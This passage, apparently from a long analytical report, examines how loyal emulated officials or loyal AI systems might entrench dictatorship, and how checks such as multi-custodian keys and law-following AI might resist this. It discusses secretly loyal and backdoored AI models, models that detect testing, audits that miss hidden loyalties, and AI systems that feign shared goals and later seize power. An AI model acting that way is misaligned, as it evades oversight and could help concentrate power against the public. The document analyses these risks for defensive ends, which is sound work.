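A safer arrangement would require several custodians to agree before anyone could start or replace the guards. Cryptographers have known since 1979 how to divide a secret key among several people so that a chosen number of them must combine their shares to use it. Suppose there are five custodians, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of turning against the president this year. If any one of them can use the key alone, the chance of misuse is 23 per cent. If all five must agree, the chance of misuse falls to 3 in 10 million, but the chance that somebody blocks the guards' next restart is 23 per cent. If three of the five must agree, misuse and a blocked restart each have a chance of about 0.1 per cent.

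Even with the compromise of three out of five, any three custodians could refuse to restart the guards until the president gave them something. They would have the same sort of hold over him that a dictator's allies have in Svolik's account, and he would again have to share power. He could avoid this by giving all five shares to copies of the captain, but if the copies all turned together, they would protect him no better than a single custodian.

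The president could also copy several people instead of one. The table below uses the earlier example of 20 commanders and a coup that needs eight. It assumes that copies of the same original always act together and that each original has an independent 5 per cent chance of turning against the president.

| Number of originals | Commanders copied from each | Originals needed for a coup | Chance of a coup in a year |
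|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 9.8% |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 1.4% |
| 10 | 2 | 4 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 1 | 8 | 3 in a million |

Using two originals is riskier than using one, because copies of either could carry out a coup alone, although the other ten commanders might resist. The risk then falls quickly as the number of originals rises. But the figures for many originals are probably too optimistic, for the same reason as the figure for independent humans. The same examiners chose all the originals with the same tests, so the originals may share whatever weakness the tests missed.

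Each extra original also needs her own round of testing, and her copies form a group that may favour its own members. Hanson calls such groups clans and expects them to be more prone to nepotism than families are today. He thinks that shifting coalitions of clans might dominate the politics of cities and firms. In the Overcoming Bias post *Cooperate or Specialize*, he argues that emulation societies would be wary of clans because their members have stronger reasons to help each other than relatives do. A president with ten originals might find that his officers had split into ten factions, somewhat as Syria's officers once did. If all the officers were loyal, the factions would compete to serve him, which is less dangerous than trying to replace him. But each faction might sincerely believe that he would be safer with more of its own members in charge.

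The different clans could also watch one another. Shulman designed such a system for two countries that want a treaty but don't trust each other. Each country is staffed by copies of a different mind and contributes some of them to joint inspection teams. Every inspector has an independent way to raise the alarm. The inspectors' messages are short and public, which makes it hard to hide codes in them. The countries regularly return the inspectors to their saved states, so that neither needs to fear that the other will use what the inspectors learn to attack it.

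A president could have similar teams guard his saved states. Shulman's inspectors work for different governments, so they have a strong reason to report each other, but the president's inspectors would all work for him. They might trust one another too much to check carefully. If he encouraged them to be suspicious, he would get more of the false accusations and resentment that rival security services produce in human dictatorships. He would also have to decide what to do if one inspector reported a problem and the others said nothing was wrong.

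These precautions would bring back some of the political problems that copying was supposed to remove. Without the precautions, the president might face fewer plots, but he could lose his whole staff to a single failure. Either way, his rule would still face internal checks. Copying would probably make them rarer, because a general with a grudge or a regiment that refused to leave its barracks would no longer be much of a threat. But it would also make them more serious, because the remaining dangers include every copy turning against him at once and a custodian replacing the saved state.

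Suppose the chance of such a failure is 1 in 1,000 each year. The regime would have a 95 per cent chance of lasting fifty years, but only a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand. Its fall would not necessarily free anyone. A custodian who seized the saved states would also have the computers and the machines that the copies operate, so he could create his own army and rule as dictator himself. The president's subjects would have more hope of freedom if the captain's copies turned against the president because of what they had seen in his prisons.

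## From one lasting dictatorship to a worldwide one

Foreign armies could still overthrow a dictator whose copies never failed him. To establish stable worldwide totalitarianism, he would have to absorb or outlast every state that could remove him, and his regime would then have to survive whatever else happened over the following centuries.

### How much longer a ruler might last

Svolik's figures on fallen dictators allow a rough estimate of how much loyal copies would help a dictator stay in power. Suppose that dictators rule for ten years on average and that their risk of falling is the same every year. That risk is then one divided by the average tenure, or 10 per cent a year. Regime insiders removed 205 of Svolik's 303 leaders, and the other 98 fell in other ways. If copies stopped every removal by insiders and nothing else changed, the yearly risk would drop to 98/303 of 10 per cent,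 or about 3.2 per cent. If they also stopped uprisings, resignations under public pressure and assassinations, only the 16 foreign interventions would remain.

| What could still remove the ruler | Yearly risk | Average tenure | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in Svolik's count | 10% | 10 years | 1 in 38,000 | almost none |
| Everything except insiders | 3.2% | 31 years | 4% | almost none |
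| Foreign intervention only | 0.53% | 190 years | 59% | 0.5% |
| For comparison: even odds of a thousand years | 0.07% | 1,440 years | 93% | 50% |

So a ruler who had eliminated every internal threat would still need to cut the external threat to about an eighth of its size to have a 50% chance of lasting a thousand years.

These numbers only give a sense of the problem's scale. They are for individual rulers, and a regime can outlast many of them. Svolik's count leaves out natural deaths, so the longer tenures make sense only for an emulated ruler or one who has stopped ageing. The ten-year average is an assumption, and the risk probably isn't constant, since a ruler who survives his first few years tends to be safer afterwards.

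The causes also affect one another. Argentina's military ruler, Leopoldo Galtieri, lost the Falklands War to Britain in June 1982, and his fellow generals forced him out within days. Svolik's definition counts this as removal by insiders, but a foreign defeat caused it. With loyal copies, Galtieri might have stayed in office and fought again. If copies prevented coups, a foreign government that now hopes for a coup in a hostile country would have to invade or tolerate the dictator. It might invade more often, which would raise the risk of foreign intervention above the figure in the table.

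### The totalitarian dilemma

Caplan argues that a totalitarian state faces a dilemma: contact with freer countries makes its future leaders lose their faith, while isolation makes the state fall behind. He adds that senior officials are the most exposed to foreign influence, because they are the ones who travel.

A world state would escape both problems. Its officials would have no better country to compare it with, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Caplan thinks stagnation might even help it stay in power. A government that has to keep up with its rivals must work out which changes threaten its hold on power, whereas a world government could avoid all change, which is easier.

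Tested copies might ease the dilemma without a world state. A ruler who wanted a foreign chip design could send a copy of the police captain to a richer country to get it, then delete the copy once she had handed it over. Before sending her, the examiners could show a few copies foreign shops and newspapers to see whether these would shake her faith. If they did, the examiners could look for someone less impressed. The ruler's human subjects might still be demoralised, but he would depend on them less than Soviet leaders did on theirs.

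But a design is of little use without engineers who understand it, and they would need months or years of contact with foreign colleagues. The ruler could retest the engineers every month, and he could also rely on theft. Caplan says Stalin succeeded quickly with nuclear weapons because he made them the overriding priority of the Soviet economy, but Stalin's spies had also given him the American design. A dictatorship can evidently borrow a good deal from the outside world while letting few of its people have contact with it.

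So copies could plausibly keep a regime's officials faithful while the state stayed in touch with freer countries. That would remove Caplan's main reason for expecting a totalitarian state to soften from within, though the state could still fall behind those countries.

### Would freer rivals win?

Hanson expects they usually would. He was responding to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In July 2021 Karnofsky had described virtual worlds of emulated people that would reset whenever something important, such as who held power, was about to change. Karnofsky thought whoever controlled such worlds might keep them stable for billions of years.

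In the Overcoming Bias post *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?*, Hanson objected that Karnofsky had imagined these worlds as a kind of afterlife whose inhabitants had nothing useful to do. In the economy Hanson forecasts, emulations do almost all the work, including building the computers and supplying them with power, and most of them have to work most of the time to pay for their own existence. Erasing a whole society and restoring it from a version several generations old would extend the loss of skill from resetting one worker to the entire economy, because everyone would know how to work only in a world that had since disappeared. Spies also cost money, and restricting the news deprives people of information they could use at work, so a rival that did none of this would have an economic advantage.

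How serious this is depends on whether the controls lower the state's output or slow its growth. If the secret police consume a tenth of the state's output but its economy still grows as fast as its rivals', it will stay a tenth poorer than it could have been, which many dictators would accept. If the controls instead reduce the growth rate by a tenth, the gap keeps widening. By the time a rival of the same initial size has doubled its economy ten times, the dictatorship has doubled its own only nine times and is half as large. This would take more than two centuries at 3 per cent growth a year, but only ten months in an emulation economy that doubled every month.

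In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) had reached a similar conclusion about a more sympathetic policy. He argued that if a power protected emulations who spent time on friendship, art and play, rivals who cared only about output would eventually marginalise it. He added that the power might foresee this and abandon its policy before anyone overtook it. A totalitarian ruler might likewise decide that remaking his subjects was too great a burden and settle for keeping them quiet, which would end totalitarian rule without a war. His copies would serve him just as well afterwards, so the result might be a very durable authoritarian dictatorship.

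Hanson's argument seems weaker for the state's human subjects. If emulations do the work, keeping a retired bus driver ignorant of foreign affairs doesn't slow a chip factory. The argument applies mainly to the emulations, and loyal ones would need less watching than resentful workers do. A ruler with loyal copies would also save what dictators now spend on rival armies. But free states could also employ willing copies, and those states would have no use for an expensive project to change human nature.

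Karnofsky replied in the comments that a full reset was an extreme case. A government could reset everyone's minds but keep the results of their research, so less would be lost. This would preserve knowledge that people can write down, but not practical skill or working relationships that took years to form. He also asked whether it was unreasonable to worry about this under a world government, a few closely coordinated governments, or space settlements that were easy to defend.

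Hanson had already conceded much of this. His post makes an exception for a government that rules a whole civilisation, and for a local one that can defend itself with far fewer resources than others need to attack it. Such governments might be able to keep bearing the "crazy costs" of enforcing totalitarian rule, and he wrote that he worried about them. He also thought emulation would make a world government more likely, because most emulations would live crowded together in one or a few large cities. The two men therefore disagree mainly about how likely a world dictatorship is, and less about what it could do.

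### Routes to worldwide rule

A state that developed emulation first might try to grow so fast that nobody could catch up. Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in "most important century"*, argued that a lead of a few months in AI that automates research might amount to a lead of several centuries in science and technology. Caplan considered such a breakthrough in a footnote and found it highly implausible that the first country could keep its monopoly long enough to subdue the rest, given how easily information now travels.

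Their disagreement is partly about speed. In a world economy that grows by 3 per cent a year, a six-month head start amounts to about 1.5 per cent of output. If an emulation economy doubled every month, it would grow 64-fold in those six months. Besides loyal copies, the ruler would need growth this fast, which requires power stations and factories as well as software. He would also have to keep the method secret for those months, even though an emulation is a file that a thief could steal, and stop nuclear-armed states from using their weapons before he overtook them.

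Conquest is an older route to worldwide rule. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimates that the Mongols controlled about 20 per cent of the world's land and 30 per cent of its people, and the British Empire about a quarter of both. About a third of the world's people lived under communist governments in the mid-1980s, but those governments didn't obey a single ruler, and Soviet and Chinese troops had fought each other on their border in 1969. The profile notes that almost no state has openly tried to seize a large territory for nearly fifty years, though Russia's invasion of Ukraine makes this less reassuring.

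Copies would probably help a conqueror more after his victories than before them. Genghis Khan's descendants divided his empire among themselves within a few decades of his death. A ruler who governed his conquests through copies of the police captain would have no ambitious relatives in the provinces. To win in the first place, he would still need much better weapons than his enemies, or weapons frightening enough to make them surrender. *Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk*, another chapter in the book Caplan wrote for, points out that the balance between attack and defence matters here. If defence is fairly easy, several powers can coexist even if some are hostile. If resisting a new weapon takes far more resources than using it, whoever has it will be strongly tempted to keep everyone else weak.

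Caplan expects that any world government would begin by agreement. The European Union grew out of an economic community, and he suggests that other regions may form trading blocs in response, which could become political unions and eventually merge. Environmental treaties might also lead to a world agency with power over a large part of every member's economy. He thinks nationalism rules out a world government for now, but that one will probably emerge over a few centuries. It would be democratic at first, but he worries that it might later become totalitarian, with no free country left outside it.

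In the same footnote, he reports that Bostrom suggested the opposite, that a democratic world government might protect people from totalitarianism better than the present system does. Both may be right at different times, since such a government could stop a dictator from conquering the world but would also give him a single institution to capture.

A would-be dictator could not use copies to create such a union, because its members would have to agree to it. He would need to rise to the top of a union whose members had already given up most of their own forces. Copies would then make the takeover easier. If the union's police all ran from one saved state, a small group could take control of the police in every member country at once by replacing that file.

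A few similar tyrannies could also divide the world between them, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Officials who travelled would see the same misery everywhere, and each state would only have to keep up with others that were also stagnating. Orwell adds that permanent war would keep the people in each state zealous. Caplan thinks the greatest danger to this arrangement would be secession, because each new country might turn liberal and make the remaining tyrannies look bad. If one tyranny fell so far behind that another could conquer it, the world would be a step closer to a single totalitarian state.

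Loyal copies serving as governors would make secession less likely. But worldwide dictatorship also requires that no free state survive anywhere, and that the tyrannies be unable or unwilling to destroy one another. In a reply to the 80,000 Hours profile, the researcher Althaus argues that dictatorships often cooperate, citing the alliance of Germany, Italy and Japan. He estimates that autocracies produce 20 to 25 per cent of world output, and suggests that a coalition of them might keep a similar share of the future. That would be terrible for the people living there, but it would fall well short of worldwide rule.

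On any of these routes, the ruler's rivals might have copies too. Democracies and rival dictatorships could all protect themselves from coups and mutinies, so none would gain a lasting advantage. But a country that became a dictatorship would seldom become free again on its own. Karnofsky makes the related point that a society that hasn't made its institutions permanent keeps getting new chances to do so, while a few years under a government that wants to make them permanent might settle the matter indefinitely.

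Suppose that each free country has a 0.5 per cent chance every year of falling to a dictator with loyal copies. If no such dictatorship ever ended, half the free countries would fall within about 138 years and more than 99 per cent within a thousand. If foreign intervention freed each dictatorship at the yearly rate of 0.53 per cent from the table, the dictatorships' share of countries would level off at just under half. This second result assumes that intervention stays as common as before. But as the number of free countries shrank, fewer governments would be willing to free others.

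### What "indefinitely" would take

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. That power must be able to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. A worldwide dictatorship would qualify, as would many better arrangements, such as a democratic world republic. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, though not necessarily a tyrannical one.

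Bostrom warned that a bad singleton would lack the usual remedies for bad government. When a country is badly run, others can overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or set an example for its reformers. A world dictatorship would have nobody outside to do any of this. Bostrom wrote that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance and mind control kept internal challenges from arising. This is partly true by definition, since a government that can defeat every threat will survive, but it is much less obvious that any government could keep that ability for a million years.

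According to Karnofsky, the emperors who wanted to freeze their societies all failed because they died, new generations replaced the old, and events were too chaotic for any government to control. Droughts and other natural changes also upset their plans. Most governments today don't want to freeze their societies, because they are trying to improve people's lives. Karnofsky thinks digital people could weaken all of these causes of change. For instance, emulations that never aged might fill all the available hardware, leaving no room for a new generation.

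He sees competition between societies as the cause of change that technology is least likely to remove. Competition might still end if the first state to develop advanced AI took over, if the great powers divided the galaxy and kept to their agreement, or if settlements in space were too hard to attack. He calls his original discussion "pretty hand-wavy" and says he is far from confident in it.

Finnveden and colleagues claim that artificial general intelligence would let an institution preserve a detailed statement of its values and then pursue those values competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

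The first part is fairly easy to accept. Suppose each stored copy of a single digit has a 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupted in a year, independently of the others, and a computer checks the copies every year and restores the majority version. With three copies, the chance that a wrong version wins is about 0.03 per cent a year. With eleven, it is about 4 in 10 billion, and a few more copies can make it as small as needed.

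The second part is harder, because an institution has to keep acting well in situations its founders never imagined. It would also have to stop its emulations from drifting as they learned, and Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* suggests that preventing such changes might require a completely static society. A world dictator could maintain such a society more easily than any other ruler, since he would have no competitors to keep up with.

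But a static society might cope badly with new problems. Caplan argues that totalitarian governments are worse than others at foreseeing disasters because people are afraid to report bad news, though he thinks they are in some ways better equipped to deal with disasters they take seriously. A world dictatorship would also have nobody outside it to warn it or correct its mistakes. If it misjudged a disease killing its power-station workers, or approved a faulty update for every computer running its guards, the failure could be worldwide.

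Natural disasters would also threaten a regime that depended on computers. A solar storm as strong as the one in 1859 could cut off electricity across whole continents, and the ruler's guards would stop working until it came back. Shielded generators and archives on several continents would protect him from most such events. Supervolcanic eruptions are probably at least thousands of years apart, so natural disasters alone might still leave him an even chance of ruling for a thousand years, but they would matter much more if he hoped to rule for a million.

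Settlements in space would protect the regime against a global disaster on Earth, but they could also become rivals. A signal takes more than four years to reach the nearest star, so a colony there couldn't wait for instructions or a fresh saved state. It would need its own archive, computers and custodians, and it would need the same things to break away. Bostrom notes that a government ruling all of Earth would not count as a singleton if there were independent colonies within reach.

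In a footnote to *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom proposes that a singleton send out only colonists who fundamentally want to obey its basic laws. One of these laws would require colonists to make sure that their descendants want this too. The checks would become stricter as technology improved, so that the risk of defection approached zero. The singleton could also delay expanding until its technology could reliably ensure the colonists' loyalty.

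A regime is much more likely to last if the risk of a successful defection keeps falling. If the risk is 1 per cent in every century, the regime is more likely than not to fail within about 7,000 years. If the risk is 1 per cent in the first century and then halves every century, the regime has about a 98 per cent chance of never failing in this way. But the checks would have to keep improving for ever, and a dictatorship that stays in power by avoiding all change would presumably stop improving anything.

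Hanson and Karnofsky both think that easy defence would make a lasting dictatorship in space more plausible. But it would also protect free settlements, so it might leave the galaxy permanently divided between tyrannies and free societies.

### Published estimates of the risk

Caplan and 80,000 Hours have both estimated the risk. 80,000 Hours multiplies three guesses: a 25 per cent chance that future technology, particularly AI, makes entrenchment possible, a 25 per cent chance that someone tries it, and a 5 per cent chance that they succeed.

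| Source | What the estimate covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Caplan | A totalitarian world government emerges within 1,000 years and lasts at least 1,000 more | 5% |
| Caplan | The same, if the number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| Caplan | The same, if the number of countries falls to one | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | Over roughly the next century, a leader or group gains a decisive advantage over rivals and entrenches its rule | 0.3% |

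The estimates of 5 and 0.3 per cent are closer than they look, because Caplan's risk would come to about 0.5 per cent per century if it were spread evenly over his thousand years. The definitions still differ. Caplan requires a world government that lasts a thousand years, while the 80,000 Hours profile also considers a regime that dominates only a substantial part of the world but entrenches itself indefinitely. Caplan's estimate doesn't require perpetual rule, although an earlier version of the profile said the risk was much lower than his 5 per cent because most long-lasting totalitarian regimes wouldn't be perpetual.

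None of these numbers deserves much confidence. *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024), also from 80,000 Hours, puts the chance of stable totalitarianism at "much less than 1%". Althaus quotes the profile's figure as 1 in 30,000, but the profile now gives about 1 in 330, so the estimate seems to have risen roughly a hundredfold. He also thinks it considerably more likely, perhaps above 1 per cent, that a totalitarian or fanatical regime will control a significant part of humanity's future but not most of it. Caplan wrote on Econlib in 2008 that the danger was worth thinking about but that he had never lost a night's sleep over it.

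Neither source includes an estimate of the risk from loyal copies, since Caplan's figures for new technology cover only genetic screening and the 80,000 Hours calculation is mainly about AI. An estimate for emulation would have to include the chance that somebody develops it, that a dictator gets it while it still gives him an advantage, that his copies are loyal enough, and that he or a successor who shares his aims then comes to rule the world.

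Caplan's figures suggest how much the last condition matters. If the number of countries either stays the same or falls to one, his overall estimate of 5 per cent implies about a 20 per cent chance of a single world state. Suppose that copies made lasting totalitarian government certain under a single world state, but did not make such a state more likely. Caplan's 25 per cent estimate for that case would rise to 100, and his overall estimate to about 20. Copies could raise the overall estimate further only by making a single world state more likely, or by letting a totalitarian government take over the world while many countries still existed.

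## Loyal AI systems as an earlier route, and loyalty to law instead of a ruler

A dictator can't staff his government with copies of the police captain until somebody can emulate a human brain, and nobody is close to doing that. AI systems are much further along. If a developer could make them as loyal as the captain, a ruler might never need to copy her.

### Which brains researchers have mapped and simulated

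To emulate a brain, researchers need at least a map of its wiring, called a connectome, and recordings of what its neurons do. The first connectome, published in 1986, was of a roundworm with about 300 neurons. In September, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced the largest so far, which covers the roughly 166,000 neurons in the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. The reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. At the same rate, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would take about 23 million years, so computers will have to do nearly all of the work.

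Researchers have mapped only fragments of larger animals' brains. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre with about 120,000 neurons. The largest human piece is about the same size, or 0.00007 per cent of a human brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Checking is also the main expense. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and checking the result another $7–21 billion. Recent zebrafish projects have spent roughly $100 per neuron, a rate at which a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* projects a fall towards $1 per neuron by 2030, which would bring the cost for a human brain to about $86 billion.

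A connectome also leaves out much of what a simulation needs. Mineault explains that it gives the number of connections between two neurons but not their exact strength or delay, or the electrical properties of the neurons themselves. A well-known fly simulation from 2024 instead gave every neuron the same properties and scaled every connection by a single constant, which its makers found by trial and error. It still produced some simple behaviours.

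This March, Eon Systems said it had put a complete fly brain emulation into a simulated body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* notes that the brain model was based on the 2024 simulation and that Eon had not released the part connecting it to the body. Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026) describes another project, presented at a neuroscience conference in Washington, that linked each of a digital fly's 96 leg muscles to the neurons that control it. When this fly turned, activity in the neurons that adjust its gait was similar to a living fly's.

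Nobody has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once while distinguishing individual cells. Most recordings last minutes or hours, and researchers seldom have both the wiring and the activity of the same animal's brain. Most models also leave out neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how whole circuits respond.

These gaps matter more for copying a loyal officer than for modeling a walking fly. Mineault points out that fly brains closely resemble one another and that their wiring largely determines what they do, whereas learning shapes much of the activity in a mammal's cortex. The captain presumably learned her loyalty, and it is part of what distinguishes her from other officers. Even genetically identical flies have lasting individual habits, such as a tendency to turn left. A model that reproduced one particular fly's habits would be a better precedent for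 copying the captain than a model that walks as flies generally do.

The *State of Brain Emulation Report* projects that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, and it identifies data as a bigger obstacle than computers. A human has about a million times as many neurons as a fruit fly. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human emulation as "likely a few decades away".

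### The same argument about AI

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make a very similar argument about AI in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought. Like premise 2, their argument starts with even dictators needing soldiers, officials and workers, which spreads power through society. AI systems that could do all these jobs would end that dependence. Such systems would be far more capable than today's. They would surpass the best human experts at designing weapons and planning strategy, and could control robots that replace soldiers. The report notes that many researchers and industry leaders think AI could plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years.

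They estimate that by 2030 an AI company could run 1 to 10 billion copies of a system as efficient as the human brain. Each would work about five times as many hours as a person, so together the copies would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people.

AI systems could be openly loyal to one person. In one scenario, a head of state insists during a military crisis that robot soldiers obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both him and the law, but nobody settles which takes priority, so the robots carry out some of his illegal orders. In another, a popular president replaces officials with AI systems that put his directives first and make only minimal legal checks, and the courts allow it.

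The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company might replace his engineers with AI systems that obey him, then order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation could do the same to its successors, and eventually an army might buy robots without knowing they would side with him against the government.

This argument covers more cases than the one about emulation. Caplan and Shulman were mostly concerned with what a government could do once it had power, whereas Forethought considers how someone might seize power, perhaps in an established democracy and without holding office. Forethought also considers the risk that a few people might keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup or hack the army's machines.

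The premises are otherwise much the same, except that in premise 3 the loyalty comes from training instead of a scan. Like copies, AI workers would replace the people who might refuse orders, and after a coup they could replace even the ruler's human supporters. Forethought discusses succession briefly, suggesting that AI systems could keep pursuing a ruler's goals far into the future. It also addresses premise 5. If AI research speeds up enough, the leading country may come to dominate all the others, so whoever seized power there might control the world.

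Later work has concentrated on secret loyalties. *AI Integrity* (2026) separates sabotage from subversion. Sabotage makes a model worse at its job, and performance tests can reveal it fairly easily. Subversion includes political bias, backdoors (in which a particular phrase sets off harmful behaviour) and secret loyalties.

### An emulated officer and a trained one

The captain was loyal before anyone scanned her, and her years of service are some evidence that her copies will be loyal too. An AI system has no such history. Its developers describe how it should behave in a document called a model spec, then train it to follow that description. This gives a ruler more freedom, because he can specify loyalty to himself instead of having to find a fanatic to copy. But he can't be sure what the system has learned. Like the language model trained on a diary, it may have learned only to sound right.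 The developers can add imaginary coups to the training, but what the system learns from them might not carry over to a real one.

Examiners can test copied officers and AI officers in much the same way, because both are files that can be restarted. Some current AI models can often tell that they are being tested, like the captain who suspects that every plotter is an actor. AI systems are easier to examine in one respect, because examiners can inspect the material that shaped them but not the childhood that shaped the captain. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that audits rarely exposed a hidden loyalty to one politician, but that screening the training data did better. Forethought accordingly wants auditors to see the training data, code and logs as well as the model.

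A problem may be impossible to fix even after it is found. *AI Integrity* points out that developers train the most advanced models on trillions of tokens, which are small pieces of text. This makes it hard to trace a bias to particular examples, or to remove it without making the model less capable. A ruler who wanted to remove a minister's disloyalty but keep her knowledge would have a similar difficulty.

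The captain's human motives make her more familiar than an AI system, but also more troublesome to a ruler. She may love her daughter, resent her colonel or hate the idea of being deleted, whereas an AI system has no family and needn't mind being switched off. But an AI system also has no natural reluctance to shoot people, and Forethought regards human reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders as a crucial check on power throughout history. An AI soldier will have something like a conscience only if its training produces one, so the developer would largely decide whether the ruler's army could refuse his orders.

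Training might also give a system aims that nobody intended. Forethought considers a leader who stages a coup with AI systems that only pretend to share his goals. The coup might succeed, and the systems might later take power from him. Over thousands of years, rulers have learned why guards betray them, but almost none of that knowledge would help with such a system.

Developers already run copies of the same trained AI model in a vast number of conversations at once, and many of these start with no memory of the others, so Shulman's resets are close to ordinary practice. If a state relied on one model, every ministry would have that model's weaknesses, just as it would if staffed by copies of the captain. A dictator who bought the model from a foreign company would also have to worry that it was secretly loyal to the seller.

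A revolt among such systems would be hard to interpret. Suppose that 1,000 copies of one model guard a ministry and 600 of them join an attack on it. Since the other 400 stay out, the copies can't be acting as a single mind. But if they could exchange messages, the ruler couldn't tell whether the 600 had each reached the same decision alone or had persuaded one another. To find out, he could restart them all from the same state and stage the same events with messaging cut off.

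Timing is probably the most important difference. Even if AI that can replace most officials takes longer than five or ten years, it may well arrive before human emulation. AI systems might speed up brain research and shorten the gap, but the ruler would then already have capable AI when emulation arrived. The LessWrong memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* examines the hope that emulation might still be useful early on, by supplying large amounts of trusted human thinking during a critical period. A dictator might have the same hope if he trusted the captain more than a machine.

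The ruler might still want emulation for himself. An AI system trained on his speeches and decisions could carry on his policies, but he might not regard it as a continuation of his own life, and officials might not accept it as their president. So loyal AI could take the place of Shulman's imagined staff well before anyone could offer the ruler a successor with his own memories.

### Copies loyal to a constitution

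Shulman noted that a state could use the same kind of copied staff to enforce a liberal democratic constitution rather than a ruler's orders. It would look for an officer who would always refuse to keep a president in office after an election loss. Ten thousand copies of her would make a military coup very difficult, and they would serve whoever won the next election. The governing party and the opposition could each test her saved state before agreeing to appoint her, examining her much more thoroughly than they could examine a human police chief.

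The legal scholars O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter make a comparable proposal for AI in "Law-Following AI" (*Fordham Law Review*). As *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates it, advanced AI agents should have a general obligation to obey the law, and developers should design them to refuse illegal acts even when those acts would serve the people the agents work for.

The proposal draws on the law of agency, which covers people who act on behalf of others. An accountant who falsifies records on her employer's instructions is responsible for what she did, so she has a reason to refuse. Without this rule, employers could profit from crimes by getting somebody else to commit them. A court can't send an AI agent to prison, so the threat of prison can't deter it. Unless its developers make it refuse, its employer can use it to help commit crimes.

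*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes this as part of a new field called legal alignment. It also observes that people once wrongly predicted that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone had a credible way to make them safe. Governments may therefore adopt such agents before anyone has made them reliably law-abiding.

Forethought also recommends that AI systems follow the law, but it doesn't rely on this alone. Its other safeguards include the following:

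- no single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup;
- several officials should have to approve major orders, and a court might be able to veto them;
- governments should buy military systems from several suppliers that use AI from different developers;
- AI systems should alert independent people if someone asks for help with a coup.

A leader could not remove all of these alone, since some would be terms in a supplier's contract. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader might remove many of them, but still expects them to help, because many people who would seize power if it were easy might not make much effort to do so.

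These measures would probably work well against an ordinary coup. If a president ordered robots to arrest the legislature, the order would be plainly illegal, so the robots should refuse and raise the alarm. Robots under other commanders could stop any that obeyed.

### A ruler who changes the law

A ruler can also take power through steps that are legal or arguably legal. El Salvador's constitution barred presidents from serving consecutive terms. In 2021, President Nayib Bukele's party won two thirds of the seats in the legislature. When the new legislature first met, it dismissed the five judges who ruled on constitutional questions. The judges declared their dismissal unconstitutional, but police escorted their replacements into the court. That September, the new judges ruled that Bukele could run again. He won easily in 2024, and the legislature abolished presidential term limits the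 following year.

Suppose that law-following copies had staffed the police. The legislature could lawfully dismiss judges on certain grounds, and the judges could lawfully strike down acts of the legislature, so an instruction to obey the law would not have told the copies whom to let into the building. But once the new judges were inside, the court with the final say approved the later steps. Copies that never refused a lawful order would have enforced all of those steps, probably more reliably than human officials.

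So it matters a lot who interprets the law for the copies. Forethought discusses three possibilities for AI systems, and each would have had a different effect in El Salvador.

The systems could follow what a law's drafters intended. This would probably have blocked Bukele's second term, since the constitution's drafters clearly wanted to prevent consecutive terms. But it would give the drafters of future laws a dangerous amount of power, because they might have intentions that nobody else could find in the text.

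Alternatively, the systems could defer to a court, but then a president who appointed the judges would control the army and the police through them. The judges could also take power themselves by ruling that they held every power of government. Forethought points out that human soldiers would be unlikely to support such a ruling. It suggests that AI systems might instead predict what the judges would say if acting in good faith. This would give some protection against a court full of the president's friends, though somebody would have to decide what good faith required.

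Finally, the systems could judge for themselves whether a reading of the law was reasonable. Copies of one officer would then settle constitutional disputes for the whole country, probably all in the same way. Human police officers might disagree with one another, which would at least give the two sides a reason to negotiate.

Forethought doesn't choose among these. Its firmest advice is to put a great deal of effort into finding difficult cases in advance and testing the systems on them. The dismissal of constitutional judges is an obvious case to include. But the testers would need to know the right answer, and people disagree about that in a real crisis. Bukele, for example, was very popular, and many Salvadorans thought the old judges were obstructing an elected government.

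It also matters which version of the law the copies are loyal to. If the captain is loyal to the constitution as it stood when the government scanned her, she will resist reforms as well as abuses. Copies saved in 1919 and loyal to the United States Constitution of that year would have turned women away from many polling stations in November 1920, three months after the Nineteenth Amendment gave them the vote. If she is loyal instead to the constitution as properly amended, a ruler with enough votes can change what she is loyal to.

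Germany's constitution offers a partial solution. It forbids amending certain principles, including democracy, and since 1968 it has given Germans a right to resist anyone who tries to abolish the constitutional order, if no other remedy is available. Copies loyal to such a constitution could refuse an order that a captured court had approved. But the copies would have to decide when no other remedy was left, so this again depends on their judgement.

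A ruler might not even need to change the law. Forethought notes that governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully. Suppose a tax office may audit any company but has enough inspectors for only 1 per cent of them each year. With copies, it could carry out monthly audits of every company that gives money to the opposition. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) makes the more general point that actions which are harmless when people take them may be harmful at the speed and scale of AI.

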